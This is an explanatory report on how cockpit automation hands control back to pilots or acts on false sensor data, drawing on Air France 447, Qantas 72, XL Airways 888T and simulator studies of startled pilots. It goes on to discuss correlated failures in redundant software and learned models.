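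The most useful message missing from the cockpit was a plain statement that the airspeeds disagreed. Engineers had designed the monitoring that changed the control law specifically to detect blockage of several pitot probes. When it detected the blockage, the central fault screen listed the consequences, including the loss of the autopilot, autothrust and protections, but not the cause. One line gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which could have led the crew to think that flying too fast was the main danger. The list also kept changing as higher-priority messages arrived.

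The pilot monitoring had to guess from these symptoms. He switched the right-hand display to a different air data source just before the original one recovered, which unintentionally prolonged his colleague's false speed reading. By about a minute after the disconnection, all three displayed speeds were correct again, but the pilots had no indication that they could now trust them.

### Guidance bars that came back by themselves

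The flight director's guidance bars disappeared when the computers no longer had two valid sources of air data. The flight director remained switched on, so the bars returned about a second after two sources agreed again, but the autopilot and autothrust stayed off until a pilot pressed a button. The BEA thought the bars' disappearance and return made them seem more credible, since a pilot could reasonably assume that the system showed them only when they were valid.

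The flight director bars returned in a different mode. Before the fault, they had guided the pilots to hold the cruise altitude. By 21 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, they were guiding them to climb at 6,000 feet per minute, roughly what the aircraft was already doing. The target later changed to a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, and the bars were visible for 49 of the 54 seconds of continuous stall warning. The new mode appeared on the display, but nobody read it out. The crew of Asiana flight 214 similarly did not notice that the autothrottle was in HOLD mode.

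During the stall warning, the pilot flying kept the nose close to the pitch indicated by the flight director's horizontal bar, on average slightly above it. The bar may have led him towards a pitch of about 12.5 degrees, which was also the figure pilots memorised for a stall warning just after take-off. The investigators thought the bars had probably influenced him. But the bars cannot have started the climb, because he first pulled back before they changed mode, and when they began to indicate a climb, they initially indicated a lower pitch than he was holding.

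### Crews who kept control

Other crews had encountered iced probes. The BEA examined 13 cases from five airlines in which Airbus A330s or closely related A340s lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected and the control law changed in every case, and the stall warning sounded in nine. Turbulence ranged from light to strong. Measured speed remained invalid for up to three minutes and 20 seconds, longer than on flight 447, but every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. Altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from some deliberate descents.

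These 13 crews succeeded by holding a normal cruise attitude or descending. The investigators found no sign that any of them had used the correct procedure, which told pilots to switch off the autopilot, autothrust and flight directors and to set a known pitch and thrust. Those settings will keep an aircraft flying safely without an airspeed reading. Four crews had not recognised the problem as unreliable airspeed. In seven cases, a pilot re-engaged an autopilot during the event, twice while the two speeds it relied on agreed with each other but were both wrong.

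A TAM flight in 2003 came closer to disaster. Both pilots pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose reached 13 degrees above the horizon. When the stall warning sounded, they pushed forward hard. The plane's altitude changed by less than 600 feet, but the violent movements briefly lifted everyone on board against their seat belts.

The good outcomes also hid the fact that crews were not using the procedure. Because none of the aircraft had strayed far from its path, Airbus, Air France and the regulators assumed that the procedure was adequate and worked on replacing the probes. Air France had modified its first aircraft the day before flight 447 took off.

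### Training or design

Airbus and Air France have disagreed bitterly about the cause. A 2014 expert report that Airbus requested blamed an "inappropriate reaction" by the crew. A court later annulled the report on procedural grounds at Air France's request, according to *Crash du Rio-Paris* (Trevidic, 2015).

There is good evidence that training was inadequate. Both copilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but at low altitude and without the flood of fault messages. Their stall exercises were also at low altitude, with plenty of notice. At cruising altitude, the angle of attack rises by one degree for every 25 knots of speed lost, compared with every 5 knots on approach, and the margin before the stall warning is small. Some training material also associated shaking with flying too fast, whereas on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. The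 pilot flying may have mistaken the shaking for a sign of excessive speed. During the stall he said "I have the impression we have speed", reduced thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Airlines have since introduced upset recovery training to address such gaps.

A crash four months earlier suggests that a pilot can make the central error without Airbus controls. When a stall warning shook his control column, the captain of a Colgan Air turboprop responded with the wrong inputs and stalled the aircraft.

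The case against the design rests on the missing message, the guidance bars and the stall warning. The 13 other events limit that case, because those crews had similar cockpits and did not pull themselves into a stall, so the design alone cannot explain why one pilot did. The events also strengthen the case, because a procedure that none of those crews used was not much of a safeguard, and retraining two copilots would not have fixed that. Many of the crews whose accounts the BEA compared had also regarded the stall warning as inconsistent with their situation. The investigators concluded that the warning's design and pilot training together did not reliably produce the expected response.

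The accident also undermined the safety rating for the loss of airspeed data. This failure had been rated "major" on the assumption that pilots would keep control, recognise the problem and find the procedure. EASA had reviewed earlier icing events, confirmed the rating and decided not to make new probes mandatory.

### The criminal case

French investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, but an appeal court sent it to trial two years later. The trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. It found errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors appealed the acquittals.

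On 21 May 2026, the appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros (summary by the Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). The court called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026).

The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) sets out four faults by Airbus:

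- It had not added a message explaining the origin of the failure, although earlier incidents had involved all three probes.
- It had not introduced a suitable stall recovery procedure.
- It had kept the failure in the "major" class, when "hazardous" would have allowed the authorities to ground the aircraft.
- It had been slow to inform airlines.

Air France's faults were inadequate training and a failure to learn from its own crews' reports of icing. The judges found that each fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths, and rejected the defence that the pilots' errors had broken the chain of causes. They also relied on experts who thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, though the BEA had been more pessimistic about its chances once it had fallen back to that height.

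Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court. Airbus noted in its statement, *AF447 Flight* (2026), that the judgment contradicted the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that a lawyer for the families said another full trial was possible, and quotes analysts who doubted that the ruling would change regulators' views of the accident.

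### What pilots need at a handback

Automation often disconnects because conditions have become too difficult for it, so pilots take over when flying is harder than usual. Designers cannot prevent every such handback, but they can make the cockpit show immediately what has failed and what still works. On flight 447, a useful message would have shown that the airspeeds were unreliable, that the autopilot, autothrust and stall protection were unavailable, and that the attitude display and engines still worked. It would also have given a pitch and thrust to hold. The computers had already detected that the airspeeds disagreed, so displaying the cause would not have required a new sensor.

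Correctly listing what still works is harder. The A330's stall warning depended on airspeed in two ways, although pilots might expect a warning based on angle of attack to keep working when airspeed readings are lost. Designers have to trace each function to the measurements it uses before they can promise that it is still available. This is particularly difficult for a learned controller whose dependencies nobody wrote down.

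Designers also have to choose what to put first, because a startled pilot may take in only one line. When the BEA simulated the first 50 seconds without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. The most useful first line for the pilot flying would have been an instruction to keep the wings level and hold the existing pitch.

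## Experiments on startled and surprised pilots

Inside Science notes that an autopilot that shuts off suddenly, as on Air France 447, can both startle and surprise its pilots. Startle is a brief, involuntary physical and emotional reaction to a sudden intense stimulus, such as a loud alarm. Surprise is the recognition that events do not match expectations, and it can last until the person forms a new understanding of them. Lightning can startle a pilot who expected it, while a slow drift off course can surprise a pilot without startling them. Designers may prevent startle by making an alarm gentler, but this does not explain to the pilot what has happened.

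### How startle and surprise work

Martin, Murray and Bates (2013) report in *Pathological Reactions* that the first signs of the startle reflex can appear as early as 14 milliseconds after the stimulus, whereas the brain needs more than 500 milliseconds to process something new. Startled people blink, and the muscles in their arms and legs contract. If they judge the situation to be threatening, their heart and breathing speed up and adrenaline enters the blood.

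The effects of startle on performance last seconds rather than minutes. *Auditory Alert Characteristics* (Peryer, Noyes and colleagues, 2005) cites a 1970 experiment in which an unexpected burst of noise disrupted a tracking task. The disruption was worst in the first two seconds and still significant up to ten seconds later. Martin and colleagues cite experiments in which a severe startle impaired thinking and dexterity for up to 30 seconds.

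A pilot can make large control inputs in that time. *Startle Effect* (Jackman, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 flight on which a gust set off the overspeed warning. The pilot monitoring disconnected the autopilot and pulled back on his sidestick for six seconds, at one point three-quarters of the way to the stop. He told investigators he did not remember doing it. The BEA thought the movements were probably reflexes.

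Surprise takes longer to resolve because the pilot has to work out what is happening. *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) proposed a model based on frames, which are mental structures that group related knowledge and procedures. A frame guides what a person looks at and how they interpret it. The pilots of Asiana 214 thought the autothrottle was controlling their speed, so thrust levers at idle looked normal to them.

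When new information clashes strongly enough with the frame, the pilot is surprised and has to find a frame that fits, which the researchers call reframing. The pilot can't reliably pick the right procedure until then. Reframing takes deliberate effort, and stress interferes with it. A stressed pilot may adopt the first explanation that partly fits, or may have no explanation at all. Attention can then narrow to whatever seems to confirm the wrong frame, according to *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise*. Startle can therefore do harm after it has faded if it leads the pilot to a wrong frame in the first few seconds.

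### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies that followed the pattern of their training. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in other ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Casner said that in a typical drill, "people know exactly what's coming and when".

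That experiment did not establish how much of the difficulty came from surprise, because the researchers did not report checking whether the pilots felt surprised. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) included such a check and had each pilot face the same stall twice, once with advance warning and once without.

Twenty airline pilots, with an average of about 7,000 flight hours, first practised recovering from stalls and unusual attitudes in a motion simulator. Each pilot then faced two stalls, one expected and one a surprise, and half had the surprise first. In both, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator quietly trimmed the nose up. Before the expected stall, the researchers told the pilots that it would happen as they crossed a landmark three minutes later. Before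 the surprise stall, they falsely said that the stall exercises were over and the next part was about sensory illusions. Just as the surprise stall began, they asked the pilot to rate any motion sickness on a scale mounted beside the thrust levers.

| Step in the recovery | Pilots who met the criterion when expecting the stall (of 20) | When surprised (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle early | 11 | 6 |
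| Start by pushing the nose down | 16 | 6 |
| Push down enough and avoid setting off the stall warning again | 10 | 5 |
| Use pitch trim to help | 9 | 3 |

Fourteen pilots met fewer criteria when surprised, and none met more. The average time before the first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, though some of that delay probably came from looking away at the sickness scale. All the pilots recovered safely, and they lost on average less than 200 feet more altitude when surprised.

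On a scale of 0 to 10, the pilots' ratings of surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 and of startle from 1.2 to 4.3. Anxiety did not rise significantly. So pilots can lose track of a procedure they practised within the hour without feeling much more afraid. But many had not mastered the procedure, since four failed to start by pushing the nose down even when they knew the stall was coming. Landman and colleagues could not rule out that fuller training would have made the pilots resistant to surprise.

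### Startle just before a decision

Martin and colleagues tested how startle affects pilots when they have little time to recover. Eighteen pilots qualified on a large jet flew a simulated approach in cloud towards the decision altitude, where they must abandon the landing if they cannot see the runway. The cloud extended 100 feet below that altitude, so the correct action was to abandon the landing. The researchers introduced a startling stimulus 40 feet above the decision altitude.

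Five pilots performed normally and six reacted slightly late. The other seven either impulsively abandoned the approach at once or reacted after a significant delay. Three pilots descended below 100 feet, and two of these approaches set off the ground proximity system's "pull up" warning. Two pilots continued severely unstable approaches to landing.

The researchers counted all seven as performing very poorly, but climbing away too early is a much safer mistake than descending blind. The sample was also small. Seven out of 18 is 39 percent, but the true share among similar pilots could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent.

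### Thinking while flying

The newest of these experiments measured how much mental capacity pilots have left after an unexpected event. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), 26 professional pilots each flew a simulated light twin-engined aircraft alone. As they flew, they heard a number every two and a half seconds and clicked a button once if it was odd or twice if it was even. Slower correct answers suggested that the event was taking up more of their attention. After each of eight flights, the pilots rated their startle and their surprise from 1 to 5.

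| Event | Pilot had to correct the aircraft's motion | Startle | Surprise | Average slowing (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Yes | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.46 |
| One flap stuck | Yes | 2.6 | 4.2 | 0.33 |
| Cargo slides backwards | Yes | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.33 |
| False stall warning | No | 2.9 | 4.3 | 0.29 |
| Main display goes black | No | 2.1 | 3.9 | 0.17 |
| Lightning strike | No | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.12 |
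| Normal take-off | No | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.13 |
| Normal landing | No | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.09 |

After adjusting for differences between pilots and between events, the researchers found that each extra point of startle was associated with answers that were 49 milliseconds slower. Across the whole scale, the difference was only a fifth of a second. Surprise had no significant effect on speed, and neither startle nor surprise had a significant effect on accuracy.

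The type of event made more difference. Lightning startled the pilots most, but it slowed them only about as much as a normal take-off did. Its effect faded quickly, and so did the effect of the blank display. When the pilots had to correct the aircraft's motion, they stayed slower through all 28 seconds of measurement. They also stayed slower after the false stall warning, which needed no correction but kept sounding. Chen and colleagues could not separate the effect of manual control from other differences between the events, so this comparison is only suggestive.

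Results from 2025 are mixed. Chen and colleagues report that Duchevet and colleagues also found an effect of startle but not of surprise. Schwartz and colleagues found no harm from startle in a laboratory task, and a slight improvement when the task was demanding. Chen and colleagues suggest that people with only one task and no sense of threat can compensate quickly.

The lack of a surprise effect does not contradict the stall experiment. Pilots must understand what has gone wrong with the aircraft to choose a recovery procedure, but not to sort odd numbers from even ones. Chen and colleagues also thought their events might have been too simple to require much reframing.

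### Recovery routines and varied practice

Several groups have tried teaching pilots a short routine for the moments after a shock. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) tested one called COOL in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*. The pilot calms down by taking a deep breath and relaxing the shoulders and hands, observes by calling out the basic instrument readings, outlines what may be wrong, and leads by making a plan and carrying it out.

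Twelve airline pilots learned the routine and twelve others received control training. All then flew four scenarios, including a cargo shift and an airspeed display that gradually read too low. The pilots who had learned the routine carried it out in full 90 percent of the time and rated its usefulness 4 out of 5. They made significantly better decisions than the control group, but their immediate responses were significantly worse. Some started the routine at the wrong moment, although the researchers had stressed that flying the aircraft came first. When the cargo slides backwards, the pilot has to push the nose down quickly, before stopping to take a deep breath.

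Evidence for other routines is weaker. An EASA evaluation tested forty volunteer KLM pilots in a session designed to fit into ordinary airline training. Pilots rated its routine, Unload-Roll-Power, at 8.3 out of 10 and called out more observations. But Landman and colleagues point out that the pilots' task was to perform the routine properly, so the results could not show whether it improved decisions.

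*Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017) describes a study of forty two-pilot crews by Gillen, a United Airlines captain. Some crews had a briefing and an hour's practice in making fixed callouts about pitch, power and keeping the wings level before analysing the problem. One test involved iced airspeed probes in cruise. Gillen concluded that such training could improve performance at the start of an emergency.

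The other main remedy, which Landman and colleagues also consider important, is to make practice less predictable. In one experiment, ten airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a mixed order without knowing which would come next. Ten others repeated each failure several times after a full explanation. The first group took longer to identify failures during practice, but later coped better with a surprise combination of engine and rudder trouble. When a false airspeed reading surprised both groups, they performed about equally well. Varied practice seems to have improved the pilots' understanding of the failures they practised, but not their ability to handle surprise in general.

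### Fear in a simulator

Simulator experiments may understate how much startle and surprise affect pilots. Volunteers expect something to go wrong, so Landman and colleagues invented a false purpose for part of their experiment. Volunteers also know they are not in danger. Chen and colleagues thought their pilots' startle was probably weaker than in a real emergency. *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots* describes how a startle in threatening conditions worsens the stress response, especially if the threat persists.

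Other features of the experiments may exaggerate the effect. In the COOL study and the 2026 experiment, airline pilots flew a light aircraft alone, with no colleague to notice a mistake or take over. Surprises are common in airline service and usually have no serious consequences.

Accounts of real emergencies capture fear better than simulator experiments do, but they depend on memory and on which pilots come forward. Martin and colleagues interviewed pilots about 45 critical events, and the pilots described some denial, usually brief, in 15 of them. One first officer recalled a captain who froze during a steep descent. The first officer tried to take control and hit the captain, who recovered only when an apartment building came into view. None of the simulator experiments described here produced a comparable reaction.

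### The first seconds of a handback

None of these experiments compared different ways of handing control back, so their lessons for designers are inferences. The stall experiment offers the best support for advance notice. When pilots knew what was coming, they could reframe beforehand, and 16 of the 20 began the recovery correctly, compared with six when they did not know. But this notice was unusually good because it told them both what would happen and where. A message such as "be ready to take over" might help much less. Learned automation may give no notice at all if it cannot recognise that an input is unfamiliar.

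When automation can't warn pilots before handing back control, designers can at least make the handback less startling. In Peryer and colleagues' survey of 50 commercial pilots, 74 percent said a cockpit alert had startled them. Loud sounds that begin abruptly are the most startling, so an autopilot disconnection alarm could start more softly. It should also stop once the pilots have taken control, given how long the false stall warning slowed the pilots in Chen's study.

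Ideally, the aircraft would stay steady while the pilots work out what has happened. If the automation held pitch and bank for another 10 to 30 seconds, the worst of the startle would pass before anyone had to fly by hand. This could in principle work without airspeed data, because it needs only the aircraft's attitude. The automation would have to disengage immediately if a pilot moved the controls or the attitude became unsafe.

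The COOL results suggest that the first instruction should be a physical action and that diagnosis should wait until the aircraft is under control. But no single action suits every failure. Holding the current pitch is right when the airspeed display fails in level cruise but wrong when the wing has stalled. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022) argues that advanced aircraft have too many possible states for "if-then" checklists to cover. Designers would therefore have to base the first instruction on the aircraft's measured state, and omit it when the measurements are too unreliable.

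## Flights in which automation trusted false data

On Air France 447, the computers detected that the airspeeds disagreed and returned control to the crew. Automation can also fail to detect false data and carry on flying, as happened on three airliners within five months in 2008 and 2009. In one case the automation relied on a single altimeter, in another on a filter with an unforeseen gap, and in the third on a vote in which two of the three sensors had frozen.

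### A height of minus eight feet

Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 with 135 people on board, was approaching Amsterdam on 25 February 2009. The 737 has two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing a radio signal that bounces off the ground. The left one had been giving wrong readings since shortly after take-off. On the approach it read minus 8 feet while the aircraft was at 2,000 feet.

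The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) explains how a false height reading of minus 8 feet led the autothrottle to cut the engines' power. The autothrottle normally took its height from the left altimeter. It switched to the right one only if the left system detected its own error, and the left system classed minus 8 feet as valid. The autothrottle has a mode called "retard flare", which is meant to bring the thrust levers back to idle just before touchdown. This mode engages only when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are extended past 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle is controlling speed, and the aircraft is not holding or moving to a selected altitude. The false height met the first condition throughout the approach. When the crew stopped holding 2,000 feet and selected a rate of descent, the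 aircraft met the rest, and the levers moved to idle.

At first nothing looked wrong, because the aircraft had joined the approach above the correct path and was descending steeply to reach it. The descent kept its speed between 158 and 169 knots even with the engines at idle. The speed began to fall steadily only when the aircraft reached the path, at about 1,300 feet. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was accurate, and kept raising the nose to stay on the path, while another part of the automation was carrying out a landing.

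The word RETARD appeared on both pilots' displays. Speed dropped below the selected 144 knots at 750 feet, and the stall warning began at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the control column and thrust levers forward. The captain then took over, apparently interrupting him, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back. The crew applied full thrust nine seconds after the warning began, but the aircraft had already stalled about 350 feet above the ground. It hit a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway, and nine people died, including all three pilots.

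The crew knew something was wrong with the altimeter. A landing gear warning had sounded several times, once above 8,000 feet, and the captain had remarked "radio altimeter". The third pilot mentioned the failure again during the final approach. But neither their manuals nor their training covered the autothrottle's dependence on the left altimeter. The board also blamed the crew for failing to monitor the speed and for continuing an approach they should have abandoned.

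Since 2004, Boeing had told airlines not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for an approach if a radio altimeter was already out of order before departure. It argued that the same rule would be too restrictive in flight, because the second altimeter could take over if the first failed. But the second could take over only if the first signalled its own failure. The computers could have compared the two altimeters' readings. This would not have identified the faulty one, but a disagreement of 2,000 feet would have been reason enough not to start a landing mode. Boeing's MCAS, a control function on the 737 MAX, later acted on a single angle-of-attack sensor.

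### How three sensors vote

With three sensors, computers can usually identify which one has failed. In majority voting, they reject a reading that differs from the other two by more than a set tolerance. In median voting, they use the middle value, so one very inaccurate sensor has almost no effect. The table applies both methods to angle of attack, with an example tolerance of 3 degrees.

| Situation | Three readings (degrees) | Average | Median | Majority vote |
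|---|---|---|---|---|
| True angle 12, all sensors working | 11.9, 12.0, 12.1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | Keeps all three |
| True angle 12, one sensor frozen | 4.2, 12.0, 12.0 | 9.4 | 12.0 | Rejects the frozen sensor |
| True angle 12, two sensors frozen | 4.2, 4.2, 12.0 | 6.8 | 4.2 | Rejects the correct sensor |
| True angle 2, one sensor spiking | 50.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 18.0 | 2.0 | Rejects the spike |

When two of the three sensors freeze at 4.2 degrees, both methods give the wrong answer, and majority voting also discards the only correct reading. The computers can check whether the readings agree but not whether they are correct. Frozen sensors are also hard to detect early. If they freeze in cruise, when the true angle is about 4 degrees, all three readings agree until the aircraft slows down, which is when an accurate angle of attack matters most.

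### Spikes 1.2 seconds apart

Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 when one of its three air data units began sending false values in brief spikes. Each unit supplied airspeed, angle of attack and other measurements. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011), the faulty unit was probably attaching the label for one measurement to the value of another. It sent the false angles of attack as valid data, and its self-tests were not designed to detect that kind of error.

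The A330's flight control computers compared readings from three angle-of-attack sensors. If the three agreed, the computers used the average of the first two. If one of those two suddenly deviated from the other readings, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This handled a single short spike well, but a second spike arriving 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the stored value expired, could enter the calculation. With a true angle of 2 degrees and a spike of 50, the average of the two sensors would be 26 degrees, far above the stall angle, while the median of all three would still be 2.

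Two minutes after the spikes began, the computers abruptly commanded the nose down. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

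The crew had little chance of predicting this. They could see the captain's airspeed and altitude readings fluctuating, and he had switched to other instruments. A message indicated a fault in the unit's inertial measurements, such as attitude, but none indicated a fault in its air data or a flight control problem. False stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding, and the crew could not silence them.

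Airbus had developed the system in 1991 and 1992 with peer reviews, safety analysis, simulation and testing, none of which exposed the gap. The ATSB classed the effect as "hazardous" but judged the design to be within the limit of about one in 10 million flight hours, because this was the only known case in more than 28 million. A single event is weak evidence for a rate, though, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 5 million hours. Airbus still redesigned the calculation.

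### Two frozen sensors against one

Seven weeks later, on 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. XL Airways Germany was returning the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and flight 888T was a check of its systems. Maintenance workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, probably without properly covering the gaps around the angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into at least two of the sensors. It froze in the cold air at about 32,000 feet, and the sensors' vanes stuck at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, according to AeroSafety World.

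The three sensors were the same type, and workers had washed them together in the same way. Two of them therefore failed from a common cause, as Air France 447's probes did when they iced over six months later. *German Investigators Cast Wider Net For Frozen AOA Sensors* (2015) describes how the A320 family's flight control computers use majority voting. Because the two frozen sensors' readings were only half a degree apart, the computers accepted them as valid.

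One item on the checklist was to slow the aircraft until the envelope protection intervened. Airbus specified a height of at least 10,000 feet for this check, but air traffic control had refused the crew's earlier request to manoeuvre, and they began it at about 4,000 feet during the approach. Albright (2016) notes in *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* that the pilots had neither formal training for such a flight nor a specified test procedure. The captain pulled the sidestick fully back and waited for the protection, which could not activate because the computers were using an angle of attack of about 4 degrees.

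The third sensor set off the stall warning at 99 knots. By then, the automatic trim had moved the stabiliser fully nose-up. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the stick forward, but the aircraft rolled and pitched violently and its airspeed readings diverged. The computers treated this as a failure of all three air data units and switched to direct law, in which the pilots have to trim by hand. The displays showed a message to do so, but nobody did. With the stabiliser still at its limit, the nose went up again. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

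The same kind of fault can have the opposite effect. On 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze as it climbed through about 19,500 feet over Spain. They froze at about 4.5 degrees, a normal angle in the climb but too high for the thinner air and greater speed of cruise. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* gives the stall protection threshold at the aircraft's speed as 4.2 degrees. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the protection therefore lowered the nose, although the aircraft was nowhere near a stall. The computers had disregarded the correct reading from the third sensor. The crew then received a maintenance message about that sensor and briefly switched off the air data unit connected to it, which did not help. EASA later issued an emergency directive.

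On flight 888T, frozen sensors blocked a protection that the pilots were counting on, and on the Lufthansa flight they triggered one that the pilots did not need. Designers therefore cannot make a voting system safe simply by choosing a fallback value, because a low angle is safe in the Lufthansa case but fatal in the case of 888T.

### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320, was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet over the Gulf of Mexico when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. The autopilot stayed engaged and corrected the path after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB text reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). Preliminary information from the BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on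 30/10/2025* suggests the drop happened as control passed from one elevator aileron computer to another. These computers move the surfaces that control pitch and roll.

Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) said its analysis of the event had shown that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Its message to airlines, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* (2025), linked the weakness to one version of the computer's software, L104. On the same day, EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight, in most cases by going back to the previous software. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft might need the work. Airlines completed most of it quickly, and FLYING's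 *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* soon reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed it.

Regulators have been more cautious than Airbus about the cause. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, calls a malfunction of the computer a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. It warns that in the worst case the elevator could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. In a notice about the directive, EASA attributed the susceptibility to a software update. Thales, which makes the computer, told Reuters that it was not responsible for that software, according to a message on a safety engineers' mailing list, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025).

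Radiation can corrupt data when a high-energy particle strikes a chip and flips a stored bit. Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that aircraft designers mainly defend against this with redundancy, since a particle normally disturbs only one computer and the others can outvote it. As a second defence, the landing gear software he helped develop for the Airbus A380 kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted, so that it could detect and restore a corrupted copy. Daniels suspects, though he describes this as a guess, that the L104 update added a function that had too little protection of this kind and that the other computers did not cross-check.

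If he is right, the old software had a defence that did not cover the new function. Developers of learned automation face a similar risk each time they retrain a network, because retraining can change how it responds to a fault that the previous version handled well. They would need to repeat every false-data test on the new version, including tests unrelated to the reason for retraining.

### Programs and networks that fail together

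Engineers have long hoped to avoid shared software mistakes by having separate teams write different programs for the same task and letting the programs vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities were given the same specification and, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

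Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more versions failed together, roughly ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. Some programmers had made similar mistakes, while others had made different mistakes that happened to affect the same difficult inputs. Using separate teams therefore does not guarantee that programs will fail independently, although a vote among them can still be more reliable than a single program.

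Models trained on overlapping data have even more in common than those students' programs did. *Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos et al., 2020) compared which images vision networks and people got wrong. Networks with different internal designs made remarkably consistent errors, but their errors overlapped with people's little more than chance would produce. For a system that looks for other aircraft, this suggests that a pilot looking out of the window is a better check on the first network than a second network would be.

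Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which covered more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With three wrong answers per question, random errors would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and designs differed. The 60 percent figure comes from exam questions, so it does not carry over to the cockpit. The correlation among accurate models is still a worry for designers, because they would naturally pick the most accurate models for a vote.

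Even a small overlap in errors greatly reduces the benefit of redundancy. Suppose that three networks decide by majority vote whether an image contains an aircraft, and that each misses an aircraft in 1 image out of 1,000. If their errors are independent, at least two of them miss it in about 3 images per million. Now suppose that 5 percent of each network's misses come from scenes in which all three miss the aircraft, such as a white aircraft against bright cloud. Those scenes alone account for 50 misses per million, about 17 times as many. A single network would still miss about 20 times as many aircraft as the vote, but adding a fourth or fifth network with the same weakness would not reduce those 50 misses.

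A camera network and a radar are less likely to fail together than two camera networks, because glare does not affect radar. Designers still have to look for other shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply, clock or position source, and for shared assumptions in the software that combines their outputs.

### Testing learned automation with false data

Beggs and Tucker (2018) propose in *Analogue-digital systems and the modular decomposition of physical behaviour* that the software of an autonomous system should cope with any data it may receive. Engineers cannot test a large network on every possible input, but they can test it on the kinds of failure that have already caused accidents.

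Engineers can test for dependence on a single source by falsifying one input at a time and measuring how far the controller's output moves. Training may create this dependence without anyone noticing. If three altimeters always agree in the training data, a network that uses only the left one scores as well as a network that compares all three. Engineers can counter this by adding false readings to the training data, but the network then learns only about faults that someone thought of. For example, neither Airbus nor the manufacturer of the air data inertial reference unit had foreseen the fault on Qantas 72.

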